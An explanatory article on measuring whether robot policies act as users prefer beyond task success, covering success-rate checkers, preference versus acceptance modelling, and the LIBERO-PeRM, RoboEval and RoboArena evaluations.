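# Measuring whether a robot behaves as its users prefer, beyond completing the task

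## Task success, preference and acceptance

A robot that works for people can be judged on whether it completed a task and whether it did so the way the person wanted. Roboticists routinely measure completion. There is less agreement on how to measure fit with the user's wishes, and the existing measures come from several fields, including robot learning, human-robot interaction and the design of assistive devices.

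Suppose two robots each receive the instruction "put the mug on the table". The first puts the mug on a coaster with the handle facing outward. The second swings it over an open laptop and puts it on bare wood with the handle against the wall. Both set the mug down and let go, so both succeed, but a user who cares about the table or the laptop will dislike what the second robot did. The instruction comes from *LIBERO-PeRM* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026), which pairs it with preferences about the region the robot should avoid, the direction of the handle and the protection of the table's surface.

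### Why success rate is the usual measure

A robot's policy is the program, usually a trained neural network, that turns what the robot senses into actions. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. A rollout is one run of a policy on a task, ending when the robot finishes or time runs out. A trajectory is the sequence of positions and actions within a rollout. Task success rate is the share of rollouts in which the robot reached the stated goal. The denominator includes failures and timeouts, as *ManipScope* (2026), a benchmark for instruction following, explicitly defines it.

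Success rate is a practical measure because each rollout either succeeds or fails, and two laboratories that run the same tasks can compare their percentages directly. In simulation, a short piece of code called the success checker determines the result from the objects' positions, without a human judge. *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (Song, Zhang et al., 2026) calls success rate the primary metric for comparing policies in simulation, and notes that tests on physical robots are costly and hard to reproduce. As a result, real-robot samples are small. The protocol in *SOLE-R1* (2026), a method for training robots from video, typically uses 20 rollouts per task in simulation and 10 on real hardware.

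Even this simple measure depends on choices about what counts as success. The *SOLE-R1* protocol counts a robot as successful if it briefly lifts an object and then drops it, because the goal condition has to hold at only one moment. *RoboGrade* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and colleagues, 2026) requires the goal to hold at the end. Song and colleagues audited the checkers for 142 simulated tasks and found 61 defects across 49 of them. In a task that required shaking a bottle, one checker passed a robot that had only lifted it. Another checker failed a robot that had picked up two bottles as instructed, because the code also required both to be at the centre of the table. When the researchers repaired the checkers and rescored the same rollouts, up to 9.1% of a policy's verdicts changed. Errors like the second are particularly relevant to preferences, because a checker built around one demonstrated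 way of doing a task may reject another way that the user likes better.

Robots that complete a task can also differ in how well they do it. Navasardyan and colleagues used an AI model to label about 2,300 recorded rollouts of real robots and had people review about half of the labels. Of the successful rollouts, 38.9% involved a harmful event such as a collision or spill, a repeated attempt at some step, or both. Their 0-to-5 quality score, which subtracts points for such events, matched human judgements of which of two rollouts was better about 80% of the time, while the two human judges agreed with each other 88% of the time. The statistical methods in *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) distinguish competing policies sooner when evaluators record partial progress rather than only success or failure.

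A general quality score doesn't measure how well a robot meets a particular user's preferences. Nearly everyone would prefer that the robot not drop a mug, so one scoring rule can work for all users. But people differ about which way the handle should point, so a rule for scoring that has to depend on the user. Preference satisfaction measures how far a rollout met a specified preference.

### How non-experts use a success rate

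Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates*, tested how people outside robotics interpret success rates. A robot foundation model is a general-purpose model that can control a robot across many tasks; VLAs are a common type. The researchers recruited 112 people online and excluded 11 who did not finish or repeatedly failed checks that they were paying attention to the figures. Each participant imagined the robot doing 16 household tasks at home, such as moving a bottle to the refrigerator door.

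Before each task, participants saw some combination of four pieces of information: the robot's estimated success rate on the task, a description of how it would probably fail, its real success rate on a similar task, and a description of a real failure on that similar task. The "estimates" were real results relabelled, so they were accurate. Participants then rated their confidence and comfort, watched a video of a success or a failure, and answered further questions. The researchers chose each video at random, with the odds set by the robot's true success rate, so a robot with an 80% success rate failed about one time in five.

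Participants used the success rates much as experts would expect. They reported more comfort and trust when the rates were higher, though the rates accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in their answers. Most participants called each kind of information useful: 84% for the real success rate on a similar task, 79% for the estimated rate, 71% for real failures and 63% for estimated failures. Descriptions of failure did not make participants more comfortable, but many valued them for showing what could go wrong.

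Prediction was harder, and only the estimated success rate improved participants' forecasts. With it, they were right 61.9% of the time. The average success rate across the tasks was about 66%, so someone who always predicted success would have done slightly better. The researchers counted neutral answers as predictions of failure, which may explain part of the shortfall.

Participants asked for information about more than success. The most common request, from 38 people, was for more of the same facts, but others asked about the robot's strength, sensing and speed, the difficulty of the task, and the damage a failure could do. Sheidlower and colleagues also questioned 14 people in a university lobby, where a robot arm was repeatedly trying to put soup cans on a shelf. With the robot in front of them, several raised issues the online group had not, such as how much space it would take up.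 One worried about a can landing on a ceramic tile floor.

Some participants described a minimum level of performance. One online participant felt uneasy about an estimated success rate below 70%, and three people in the lobby wanted the robot to be roughly as capable as a human. The questionnaire encouraged this kind of reasoning, since participants rated whether they would feel comfortable with the robot doing the task in their own home and, after the video, whether they would let it do the task again. They did not compare two ways of moving the same bottle, so their answers show when people would let a robot work but give little evidence of how they would like the work done.

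### Preference and acceptance

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, of the form "this person prefers X to Y". Calling something "good", by contrast, evaluates one thing at a time. Li and colleagues apply the same idea to robots, where a policy that respects a preference chooses a trajectory that the user ranks higher among those that complete the task.

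Acceptance is a person's willingness to let a behaviour stand, or to keep using the robot, given what else is available. The outside option is what the person gets by refusing. In the mug example, it might be carrying the mug oneself, asking a relative or going without coffee. Someone who can cross the room in five seconds may refuse a clumsy robot that a person with little use of their arms would keep, even if both dislike the same things about it. A high acceptance rate can therefore reflect good behaviour, poor alternatives or both.

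Most definitions of acceptance in robotics do not specify the alternative. Gaudiello, Zibetti and colleagues (2015), in *Trust as indicator of robot functional and social acceptance*, quote an older definition from information technology research, in which acceptance is the "demonstrable willingness" of a group of users to employ a technology for its intended tasks. Beer, Prakash and colleagues, in *Understanding Robot Acceptance*, distinguish between a favourable attitude, an intention to use the robot, and actual use. Ruo, Arreghini and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic analysis of requirements for socially acceptable service robots*, distinguish acceptability, a user's favourable judgement when first meeting the system, from acceptance, a favourable judgement made after long use.

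Researchers often measure acceptance with questionnaires. In *Older adults acceptance of SARs* (2022), 26 older adults used a robotic exercise trainer in their homes and rated its usefulness, its ease of use, their attitude to it and their intention to use it. Nearly half reported a high intention to use it in future. Participants did not rate another trainer or another style of coaching, so the results cannot show whether they would have preferred the same robot to behave differently. The review *Technology Acceptance in Socially Assistive Robots* found no objective indicators of acceptance to supplement the questionnaires, and cautions that favourable first impressions may change over time at home.

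The wording of an acceptance question sometimes implies an alternative. Beer and colleagues describe perceived usefulness, a standard ingredient of acceptance questionnaires, as the belief that a system would improve one's performance at a job, presumably compared with doing the job without the system. The alternative is clearer in an experiment by Gaudiello and colleagues. They asked 56 adults questions such as which of two objects was heavier, let them hear a humanoid robot's answer, and recorded whether they kept their own answer or switched to the robot's. Participants went along with the robot more on factual questions like weight than on social ones, such as which item best suited an occasion.

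### Utilities and a threshold

A small model makes the difference between preference and acceptance exact. Let x and y be two trajectories, and let u(x) be the utility of x, a number for how good x is for the user. Let b be the utility of the outside option. Then:

- the user accepts x if u(x) ≥ b;
- the user prefers x to y if u(x) > u(y).

The threshold b is an addition to the robotics definitions above. Researchers who train robots call a formula that assigns numbers like u(x) a reward function. They use "regret" to mean the value a person loses because the robot acted on a wrong estimate of that function.

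Giving every trajectory a single utility value assumes that the user's preferences are transitive, meaning that a user who prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z. People's preferences can violate this assumption. Someone might prefer one trajectory to a second because it is faster, the second to a third because it is quieter, and the third to the first because it is gentler. No set of utility values can represent this cycle, so the model is an approximation.

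People also give inconsistent answers when two options are close. A pairwise comparison is a judgement of which of two behaviours is better, sometimes with ties allowed, and the Bradley-Terry model turns many such judgements into one score per item. In its basic form, without ties, the probability that x wins against y is

P(x beats y) = exp(u(x)) / [exp(u(x)) + exp(u(y))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(u(x) − u(y)))]

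where exp(u) means the constant e, about 2.718, raised to the power u. Equal utilities give a probability of 50%, and the probability climbs towards 100% as the gap grows.

Suppose the careful robot's placement of the mug, x, has utility 2, the careless robot's placement, y, has utility 1, and the outside option, fetching the mug oneself, has utility 0.5. Both placements have higher utility than the outside option, so the user accepts both. When asked to compare them, the user chooses x with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or about 73%, because the difference in utility is 1. An evaluator who asked only "would you let the robot do this?" would record two acceptances and miss the preference for x.

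It is just as easy to mistake preference for acceptance. The formula depends only on the difference between the utilities, so adding the same constant to both doesn't change any probability. If we subtract 1 from each and keep b at 0.5, x still wins 73% of comparisons, but the user now refuses y. If we subtract 2, the user refuses both.

| u(x) | u(y) | b | What the user accepts | Share of comparisons x wins |
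|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | both | 73% |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | x only | 73% |
| 0 | −1 | 0.5 | neither | 73% |
| 5 | 1 | 0.5 | both | 98% |

Comparisons between robot behaviours therefore cannot locate b, however many a researcher collects. In the third row, the user prefers one trajectory but would refuse both, as happens when an evaluator must choose the better of two failed runs. Software that fits the model has to choose a zero point for the scores. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) makes the scores sum to zero. A positive score then means better than the average of the items in the test, and a policy can get one because the other policies tested are bad.

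Acceptance has the reverse limitation, because yes-or-no answers cannot order the behaviours above b. The first and last rows of the table both give two answers of "yes", although the preference is far stronger in the last row. Swapping the utilities of x and y in either row would not change the answers.

Changing the question can recover some of the missing information. A researcher can include the outside option in the comparison by asking, "Would you rather have the robot do it this way, or do it yourself?" The outside option then receives a score, b, on the same scale as the robot's behaviours. A researcher can also vary the outside option. If fetching the mug became easier and b rose to 1.5, the user in the example would keep the careful robot and refuse the careless one, which shows that they prefer the careful one. Ordinal ratings, which use labels such as bad, neutral and good with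 no fixed distance between them, give an order whenever two behaviours receive different labels. They do not by themselves determine b, since a person may accept a behaviour they call bad if the alternative is worse.

Any measurement of how well a robot suits its users should be reported with who judged the behaviour, what alternatives they saw, and what they would have lost by refusing it. In the online study by Sheidlower and colleagues, paid volunteers judged recordings of other people's robots. They saw only one attempt at each task, so they had no alternative to compare it with. They would have lost nothing by refusing the behaviour, because no robot was coming to their homes and none of their own chores depended on one.

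## LIBERO-PeRM: scoring preferences automatically in simulation

LIBERO-PeRM, which Li and colleagues released in October 2026, uses software instead of a human judge to check both whether a robot finished its task and whether it respected a written preference. It builds on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tabletop tasks for a robot arm, and adds the preference to the instruction. The preference specifies how the robot should reach the goal but doesn't change the goal.

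### The preferences and the tasks

The benchmark contains 37 preferences of three types:

- 8 motion preferences, which concern the path or speed of the movement, such as "speed up" or "keep away from stove";
- 14 skill preferences, which concern how the robot performs one step, such as picking an object up by its handle or pushing it instead of lifting it;
- 15 user profiles, which concern the object or place the robot chooses, such as "prefer red objects" or keeping food and drink in the upper drawer.

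Li and colleagues included a preference only if people could express it in words, it suited the existing scenes, it left the goal unchanged, software could measure it, and it applied to several tasks or layouts. They excluded preferences that depended on a subjective judgement with no observable counterpart, which would presumably rule out "Don't move in a way that makes me nervous."

Each task combines an instruction, a layout and a goal with one preference condition, which can be "no preference". Of the 312 tasks, 100 test single preferences, 100 test how learning changes with more data and carries over to new situations, 64 combine two preferences, and 48 involve conflicts. A further set of prompts reuses these tasks but only hints at the preference. For example, a prompt might mention that a mug has just come out of the microwave, which implies that the robot should use the handle.

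The benchmark also supplies paired demonstrations, which are recorded runs of the same task with and without the preference. To produce them, an AI model that reads images and text first adapts the scene. For a user who prefers red objects, it might add a red object of the same category and make the instruction general enough to cover both. Motion and skill preferences need no change to the layout. The model then writes one plan that follows the preference and one that doesn't, and software carries out both using a library of recorded skills. A person demonstrated each skill once, and a motion planner generated variations from random starting positions. The benchmark includes about 40,800 runs. Because the runs in a pair share a scene and a goal, a difference in behaviour should come from the preference.

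### How a run gets its score

LIBERO-PeRM checks each type of preference differently. For motion preferences, software calculates a quantity from the trajectory, such as the number of steps for "speed up" or the distance to the stove for "keep away from stove". For skill preferences, it examines key points in the movement and uses an AI model to check images for details such as whether the gripper is holding the handle. For user profiles, it records which objects the robot handled and where they went.

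The image checks are the least certain part. The AI model may judge only what is visible, such as the point of contact or the final position of an object, and must answer "unverifiable" about speed or smoothness. If independent judgements of the same images disagree, the system evaluates the run again. Li and colleagues report a failure rate below 23% for each stage that uses such a model. They also had people inspect a sample of the demonstrations and labels, which a second group cross-checked. The initial disagreement rate was 11.8%, and the reviewers settled disputed cases together.

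Each run gets a label of 0, 1/4, 3/4 or 1. The researchers set the boundaries for continuous quantities such as speed using trajectory statistics and human inspection. A run therefore counts as fast relative to other runs in the benchmark, and nobody established what speed a user would find fast enough.

The preference satisfaction score, SA, averages the labels but counts them only when the robot completes the task:

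SA = (1/N) × Σ sₙdₙ

Here N is the number of runs, dₙ is the label of run n, and sₙ is 1 if the robot completed the task in that run and 0 if it failed. Suppose a robot completes three runs with labels 1, 1/4 and 0, then fails a fourth while respecting the preference perfectly. Its success rate is 75% and its satisfaction is (1 + 0.25 + 0 + 0)/4, or 31.25%.

Giving no credit for the failed run is reasonable because a user gains little from a mug carried by the handle to the wrong place. But satisfaction can then fall just because the robot fails more often. Dividing satisfaction by the success rate removes that effect and gives the average label among successful runs, about 42% in the example.

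### Six models without preference training

Li and colleagues first tested six VLAs zero-shot, meaning without any training on the benchmark's preferences. The last three columns of the table give task success followed by preference satisfaction, in per cent.

| Model | Success with no preference | Motion | Skill | User profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 97.6 | 97.50 / 24.38 | 100.00 / 25.00 | 19.12 / 19.12 |
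| OpenVLA-OFT | 91.2 | 70.00 / 7.30 | 64.10 / 3.20 | 3.92 / 3.92 |
| GR00T-N1.6 | 88.3 | 90.00 / 20.70 | 76.92 / 11.54 | 9.80 / 9.80 |
| π0-FAST | 86.88 | 80.00 / 27.60 | 73.08 / 18.27 | 17.65 / 17.65 |
| UniVLA | 80.8 | 90.00 / 10.17 | 71.79 / 3.59 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| SmolVLA | 60.0 | 16.67 / 4.17 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 |

The strongest model overall, π0.5, completed nearly every task that came with a motion or skill preference but scored only about 25% for satisfaction. Li and colleagues conclude that it completes the task without regard to the preference. Newer models may do better. The six tested do not include a successor to π0.5 that Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) call "steerable" in *π0.7*.

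The researchers also give an overall satisfaction score for each model, but it is hard to interpret. For π0.5 it is 37.92%, which is higher than the model's score for any of the three types, so it cannot be an average of them. The same is true of three other models. The scores by type are safer to use.

### What an average of 25% can mean

For π0.5, satisfaction divided by success is 25% for both motion and skill preferences. Several patterns would produce that average. Every successful run could have received 1/4, the lowest label above zero, in which case no user got quite what they asked for. Or a quarter of the successful runs could have received full marks and the rest zero, in which case the robot fully met the preference in that quarter. A third could also have received 3/4 and the rest zero.

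Li and colleagues don't report how many runs received each label, even in their appendix on labelling, which describes the human review. The averages fit well with every run scoring 1/4. Besides π0.5, π0-FAST averages 25% on skill preferences and SmolVLA averages 25% on motion preferences. That would be a strange coincidence if each model had earned full marks in some runs and zero in the others.

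Such a split could still have a systematic cause. A robot that ignores preferences will satisfy some of them by accident. For example, a robot that normally travels in straight lines will satisfy the preference "move straight". A model that always satisfied two of the eight motion preferences this way and never satisfied the other six would also average 25%, if each preference had the same number of successful runs.

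Some of the other averages allow firmer conclusions. OpenVLA-OFT averages 5% on skill preferences. Since the lowest score above zero is 25%, at least four in five of its successful runs must have scored zero. π0-FAST averages 34.5% on motion preferences, so some of its runs must have scored 75% or 100%.

The averages also depend on the numbers assigned to the labels. If the labels were scored 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and every successful run by π0.5 received the lowest nonzero score, its motion satisfaction would rise from 24.38% to 32.5% with no change in the robot's behaviour. The benchmark's spacing makes the step from the second label to the third worth twice as much as the step from the third to the fourth, but nobody asked users whether they value the steps that way.

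### Why the two scores coincide for user profiles

For user profiles, success and satisfaction are equal for all six models, so the ratio is 100% wherever a model succeeded at all. A model can have this ratio without following the profiles well. π0.5 succeeded in 19.12% of these runs, compared with 97.6% when it had no preference to follow.

The longer prompt is unlikely to explain the fall, because π0.5 coped with equally structured prompts for motion and skill preferences. A profile changes which object or place is the right one, so a robot that chose wrongly probably failed both the task and the preference. If so, the success rate for profiles already includes the preference. A user who prefers sweet drinks might still be content with a carton of milk, but the benchmark would record a failed task. The two scores differ in some of the later experiments, so they are not the same by definition,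 but in the zero-shot results they cannot distinguish an unfinished job from a finished one that the user would have liked done differently.

Low satisfaction may also reflect a broader failure to follow instructions. In *LangGap*, Hou and Zhao (2026) kept LIBERO's scenes fixed and changed the instruction, for example to name another object or destination. The success rate of π0.5 fell from 93.8% on the original tasks to 21.4% on the altered ones, and the model failed all 260 runs in which the destination changed.

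In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) deleted the instruction, and OpenVLA-OFT performed about as well without it on one of LIBERO's four groups of tasks. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, models tended to go for the original one. A model that makes so little use of its main instruction is unlikely to follow a preference added to the end of it. The zero-shot scores therefore can't show whether a model struggles with preferences in particular or ignores most of the text.

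### Fine-tuning

Li and colleagues then fine-tuned π0.5 on the demonstrations for single preferences. They used LoRA, which trains a small number of added parameters and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. On familiar tasks and layouts, satisfaction rose to 85.37% for motion preferences, 76.67% for skill preferences and 85.22% for user profiles. The model can therefore learn these behaviours, and its poor zero-shot scores were not caused by physical limits of the simulated robot.

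Fine-tuning also lowered the success rate, from 97.50% to 90.00% with motion preferences and from 100% to 78.86% with skill preferences. Whether a user is better off with the fine-tuned model depends on how much the preference matters to them. Suppose a run is worth 1 to the user if the robot completes the task and respects a skill preference, v if it completes the task but ignores the preference, and 0 if it fails. If the original model always ignored the preference, its runs were worth v on average. Treating the labels as all-or-nothing, the fine-tuned model's runs are worth about 0.767 + 0.022v on average, which is better for the user when v is below about 0.78.

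A user who loses less than about a fifth of the job's value when the robot ignores the preference would therefore do better with the original model. If the original fully respected the preference in a quarter of its runs, the break-even v would be about 0.71. The benchmark doesn't measure v, which would require asking users how strongly they hold each preference.

Adding ordinary LIBERO demonstrations to the training mix let the model also work when given no preference, with 91% success. Training on the ordinary demonstrations first and the preferences afterwards gave only 52%. The mixture also raised satisfaction of hinted preferences from 42.64% to 70.07%.

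Li and colleagues say that mixed training weakened the learning of motion preferences, because success on those tasks fell from 90.00% to 66.88%. Satisfaction also fell, from 85.37% to 66.06%, but dividing satisfaction by success gives an average label among successful runs of about 95% with preference demonstrations alone and 99% with the mixture. This suggests that, although the mixed model failed more tasks, it followed motion preferences at least as well when it succeeded.

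### New layouts, combinations and conflicts

Much of the gain disappeared when the objects were in unfamiliar positions. Across all three types, the fine-tuned model's success fell from 84.96% to 37.49% and its satisfaction from 82.48% to 28.36%, even though the tasks and preferences were the same. Fei and colleagues found a similar weakness in ordinary LIBERO tasks. Several models still succeeded when extra objects were added but failed when the target moved, which suggests that they had memorised positions.

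For skill preferences, the satisfaction rate was still 94% of the success rate, so the main problem was completing the task. For user profiles, the success rate was 34.00% and the satisfaction rate was 20.58%, about 61% of the success rate, so the robot often completed the task without fully respecting the profile.

Spreading about 2,250 demonstrations over five layouts gave better results than concentrating the same number on two. Adding matching demonstrations without a preference also improved learning, probably because they helped the model connect the change in behaviour with the preference rather than the scene.

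Combining preferences was harder. After learning two preferences separately, the model achieved 25% success and 25% satisfaction when it had to follow both. In the reverse test, a model learned preference A alone and A together with B, then had to follow B alone. It completed the task in 37.5% of runs, but its satisfaction score was zero.

In some tests, the robot received two incompatible preferences, as "speed up" and "slow down" would be, and the score used whichever one it satisfied better. Success was 66% and satisfaction 47.75%, and the robot didn't consistently favor either preference. In other tests, the preference conflicted with the task itself. The model followed the task in 33.3% of runs, followed the preference in 29.2% and did neither in 37.5%. These percentages match 8, 7 and 9 runs out of 24, so the gap between following the task and following the preference could be as small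 as one run.

A person given contradictory instructions would probably ask which one mattered more. The benchmark gives no credit for asking, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that it does not test whether a robot can detect a conflict or weigh one preference against another.

### Jerk, path length, slips and collisions

Researchers can also measure how a robot moves without specifying any preference. Wang, Ung and colleagues (2025), in *RoboEval*, created eight simulated tasks for a two-armed robot, such as packing a box and lifting a tray, and collected more than 3,000 human demonstrations. Their measures include:

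- path length, the total distance the gripper travels;
- jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, which is high when movement is abrupt;
- slips, the number of times the robot unintentionally loses hold of an object;
- collisions, counted separately for contact between parts of the robot and contact with its surroundings.

Software calculates jerk from four successive positions of the gripper, x₁ to x₄, separated by a time step Δt:

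jerk = |x₄ − 3x₃ + 3x₂ − x₁| / (Δt)³

It then averages the result over the run. A gripper moving steadily along a line through positions 0, 1, 2 and 3 has zero jerk, because 3 − 6 + 3 − 0 = 0. A gripper that accelerates evenly through 0, 1, 4 and 9 also has zero jerk. One that stays still and then lurches, through 0, 0, 0 and 1, has a jerk of 1.

Policies with similar success rates differed greatly on these measures. In the box-packing task, π0.5 succeeded in 54% of runs and a smaller policy called ACT in 48%, a difference well within the margin of error. But ACT's jerk was about a quarter of π0.5's (6.8 m/s³ against 27.6), and its gripper travelled an average of 1.7 metres, against 4.6 for π0.5. In a block-stacking task, two other policies succeeded in 4% and 6% of runs, but one collided with itself 23.6 times per run and the other twice. Across the eight tasks, the policy with the highest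 success rate did best in only 34 of 104 comparisons on other measures.

These measures don't directly show which policy is better for a user. ACT had the lowest jerk in all eight tasks, including a handover that it completed in 8% of runs. A robot that hardly moves also has low jerk and a short path. When packing a box, ACT moved more smoothly than the people who demonstrated the task, whose jerk averaged 28.2 m/s³. Wang and colleagues attribute such differences to the small corrections people make when controlling a robot remotely. No policy matched the demonstrators' speed.

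### When smoothness measures a preference

Most users would probably want fewer collisions and slips, but whether they want smoother movement depends on the task. In *Shades of Success*, Genua, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) asked 15 people to rate 105 simulated runs from 1 to 5. They compared the ratings of the 81 successful runs with automatic measures using a rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings agree perfectly, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite.

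Across all successful runs, the correlation between smoothness and the ratings was only 0.33. It was 0.54 for closing a drawer, close to zero for poking a cube and −0.55 for inserting a peg. In the peg task, the best-rated runs lined the peg up precisely with the hole, even if the movement was less smooth. The peg correlation comes from nine runs, so its exact value is uncertain, but the differences between tasks make it hard to justify using one smoothness score for all of them.

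The raters also agreed less about quality than about failure. The reliability of a single rater was 0.82 for all runs but 0.58 for successful ones, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement. An average over 15 people is still stable, but it can hide real differences in what they value.

One response is to let people's judgements determine how much each measure counts. *Eval-Actions* (Liu, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) combines task completion, smoothness, collisions and speed into one score for recordings of real robots. With weights the researchers chose, the score had a rank correlation of 0.78 with the grades of ten experts. After they adjusted the weights to match experts' rankings of other runs, the correlation rose to 0.90, about the same as the agreement between one expert and the rest. However, the experts used a rubric that covered the same four things. The high agreement therefore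 shows that software can reproduce a shared standard, but not whether people without the rubric would care about smoothness.

People who can choose freely may prioritize something other than smoothness. In *Analysis of User Preferences for Robot Motions in Immersive Telepresence*, Mimnaugh, Suomalainen and colleagues (2021) had 36 people watch a robot's journey through a virtual museum as if they were riding on it. Twenty preferred the shortest path, twelve preferred the one with the fewest turns, and only four preferred the smooth one. The shortest path and the one with the fewest turns were both made of straight lines and turns on the spot.

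The smooth path was also about half as fast and passed closer to the walls, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of smoothness. It does show that comfort and preference can differ, since 24 people found the route with the fewest turns the most comfortable but only half as many preferred it overall.

### Whose preferences the benchmark measures

The same problem applies to LIBERO-PeRM, whose score measures how well a robot follows 37 preferences that the researchers wrote. Li and colleagues did check whether the preferences seemed realistic, by asking 15 people to rate from 1 to 10 how plausible each one would be in a household. The average was 8.35, with motion preferences highest at 9.25 and user profiles lowest at 7.73. The participants also rated how closely the demonstrations resembled a person doing the task, giving them an average of 9.11.

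Survey participants rated how plausible the preferences were, but were not asked what they would want themselves, how strongly, or what the list had missed. A participant who wants their own robot to move faster could still find it plausible that someone else would want it to move more slowly. The results therefore cannot show how common any of the 37 preferences is, and an average across them may give a rare preference as much weight as a common one. Some entries, such as throwing an object instead of placing it, are useful tests of a robot's flexibility but may matter to few households.

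The selection rules narrow the list further by excluding preferences that software cannot measure, however much people care about them, and preferences that people could show but not put into words. The tests also took place entirely in simulation, where nobody has to stand next to the arm or live with the result. Li and colleagues recognise these limits and describe the survey as initial validation.

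The paired demonstrations could support a more direct test, in which researchers show people both runs without the written preference and ask which they would choose for themselves. The answers would show how many people want the mug held by its handle. Researchers could also test acceptance by letting people choose to move the mug themselves instead. The existing scores cannot measure acceptance, because a label of 1/4 shows how far the robot departed from the request, not whether a user would have stopped it.

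## RoboArena: choosing the better of two robot runs

LIBERO-PeRM scores a robot against preferences that researchers wrote beforehand. In RoboArena, a person watches two policies attempt the same task on a real robot and chooses between them, using whatever criteria they like. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) introduced this method to rank general-purpose policies. The person also scores how far each policy got with the task, so the data show how often someone's preference differs from their own judgement of progress.

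### How a comparison works

Every laboratory in the network uses the same equipment: one Franka robot arm with a two-fingered gripper and several cameras, mounted on a mobile table. A comparison has five steps:

1. The evaluator requests a comparison, and a central server picks two policies at random. The policies run on remote computers, and the evaluator receives only their network addresses.
2. The evaluator arranges the scene and writes an instruction.
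3. The first policy runs until it completes the task or time runs out.
4. The evaluator restores the scene as closely as possible and runs the second policy.
5. The evaluator gives each run a progress score from 0 to 100, chooses the policy they preferred, and writes down why.

The two runs in a comparison must start from nearly the same conditions, but everything can change from one comparison to the next. Evaluators can therefore test whatever they like. One told a robot to do absolutely nothing, and it moved anyway. Other instructions included unplugging, uncapping and dusting things.

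The progress score reflects the furthest point the robot reached. A robot that puts a cup on a shelf and then knocks it off could still get a high score, even though its user would probably be displeased. For the preference judgment, Atreya and colleagues let evaluators decide what made one policy better, and the evaluators' written reasons are the only record of the criteria they used.

### Ranking policies that did different tasks

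The basic Bradley-Terry model gives each policy one score and treats every comparison as if it took place under the same conditions, but in RoboArena the task varies between comparisons. If a task is far too hard or very easy for both policies, the result is weak evidence of which is better overall.

Policies also have specialities. The strongest policy in the 2025 study, π0-FAST-DROID, usually did well against other policies on pick-and-place tasks but often lost at wiping, stirring or erasing. A statistical model with one score per policy would treat those losses as noise.

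Atreya and colleagues therefore extended the model. They assume that each comparison belongs to one of T groups of tasks, or "buckets". Bucket t has a difficulty τₜ and accounts for a share νₜ of all comparisons. Each policy has an overall ability θ and a separate offset ψ for each bucket, which is positive where the policy does better than its overall ability would suggest. The chance that policy A solves a task in bucket t is

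q(A,t) = σ(θ_A + ψ_A,t − τₜ)

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) turns any number into a probability. A beats B when A solves the task and B does not, so

P(A beats B) = Σₜ νₜ × q(A,t) × [1 − q(B,t)]

The probabilities of A winning and B winning don't add up to 100%, because both policies may solve the task or both may fail. The full model includes another term for ties.

The table shows the effect of difficulty when there is one bucket and no offsets. The two policies' abilities are the same in every row, and only the difficulty changes.

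| Task | A solves it | B solves it | Only A solves it | Only B solves it | A's share of clear wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 80% | 18% | 8% | 69% |
| Medium | 60% | 40% | 36% | 16% | 69% |
| Hard | 20% | 10% | 18% | 8% | 69% |

The medium task produces a clear winner twice as often as either of the other two, so medium tasks are the most informative. A's share of the clear wins is 69% on all three tasks, as the basic Bradley-Terry model predicts. Difficulty alone never changes which policy is favoured, but the offsets can, by making A stronger in one bucket and B stronger in another.

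The fitting procedure uses only the results, not the instructions, so the buckets do not correspond to known categories such as wiping or stacking. It alternates between estimating which bucket each comparison probably came from and adjusting the scores to fit. Its only data are the numbers of wins, losses and ties for each of the 21 possible pairs of the seven policies. The default setting of 60 buckets gives 420 offsets to estimate from those few counts, and a penalty discourages large offsets. It is safer to regard the buckets as a way to make the formula more flexible than as a discovery about kinds of task.

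### The 2025 study

Atreya and colleagues tested seven policies at seven universities and collected 612 comparisons. After each comparison, the evaluator ran the other five policies on the same task and scored their progress, which brought the total to 4,284 rollouts. The researchers ranked the policies by average progress score across all these rollouts and called this reference ranking the "oracle".

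The extended model's ranking came closer to this reference than those from the basic Bradley-Terry model and Elo, a related method for rating chess players. Rankings from pairwise comparisons matched the reference better than the ranking from a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks and 44 runs per policy. About 100 comparisons were enough for a good ranking, and more comparisons improved it further.

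The oracle ranks policies by average progress, which limits what these results can show about preference. A preference ranking counts as accurate only to the extent that it matches the progress ranking. If evaluators had consistently preferred a gentle policy that got slightly less done, recording that preference would have made the ranking look less accurate. The two rankings also share data, since the 1,224 rollouts in the comparisons make up more than a quarter of those used for the oracle.

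### When preference and progress disagree

In 11% of comparisons (about 67 of the 612), the evaluator's preference did not match their progress scores. They either preferred one run despite scoring both equally or preferred the run with the lower score. Atreya and colleagues do not report how many cases were of each kind, but they include the written reasons for seven comparisons with equal scores. These reasons show what a progress score can leave out.

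Several evaluators preferred the policy that went about the task more directly. In one comparison, both policies completed the task, but one did it on the first try while the other dropped the object too early and had to pick it up again. In another, both closed a drawer most of the way, but one went straight to the drawer while the other turned aside towards some plastic food before coming back. A third evaluator preferred a policy with decisive movements over one that had, in their view, almost solved the task by chance after several attempts.

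Speed mattered too. One evaluator ranked a policy that succeeded slowly below one that hesitated at first but then moved quickly.

In another comparison, the task was to take an object out of a bowl. Both policies did so and earned full marks, but the evaluator preferred the one that put the object on the table beside the bowl, calling this "the more natural thing to do".

In the two remaining cases, neither policy completed the task. In the first, both policies picked up a cup instead of pushing it, and the evaluator preferred the one that then returned to its starting position, because the other kept grabbing at the cup. In the second, both failed to put a cloth on a screwdriver, and the evaluator preferred the one that left the cloth near a banana, because the other had not come close to either object.

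Most of these reasons concern competence, which nearly every user would want. The one about the object beside the bowl comes closest to a preference about how to do the job, because another user might have wanted it somewhere else. The examples also don't fit the ranking model well, because in its formula a win means that one policy solved the task and the other failed.

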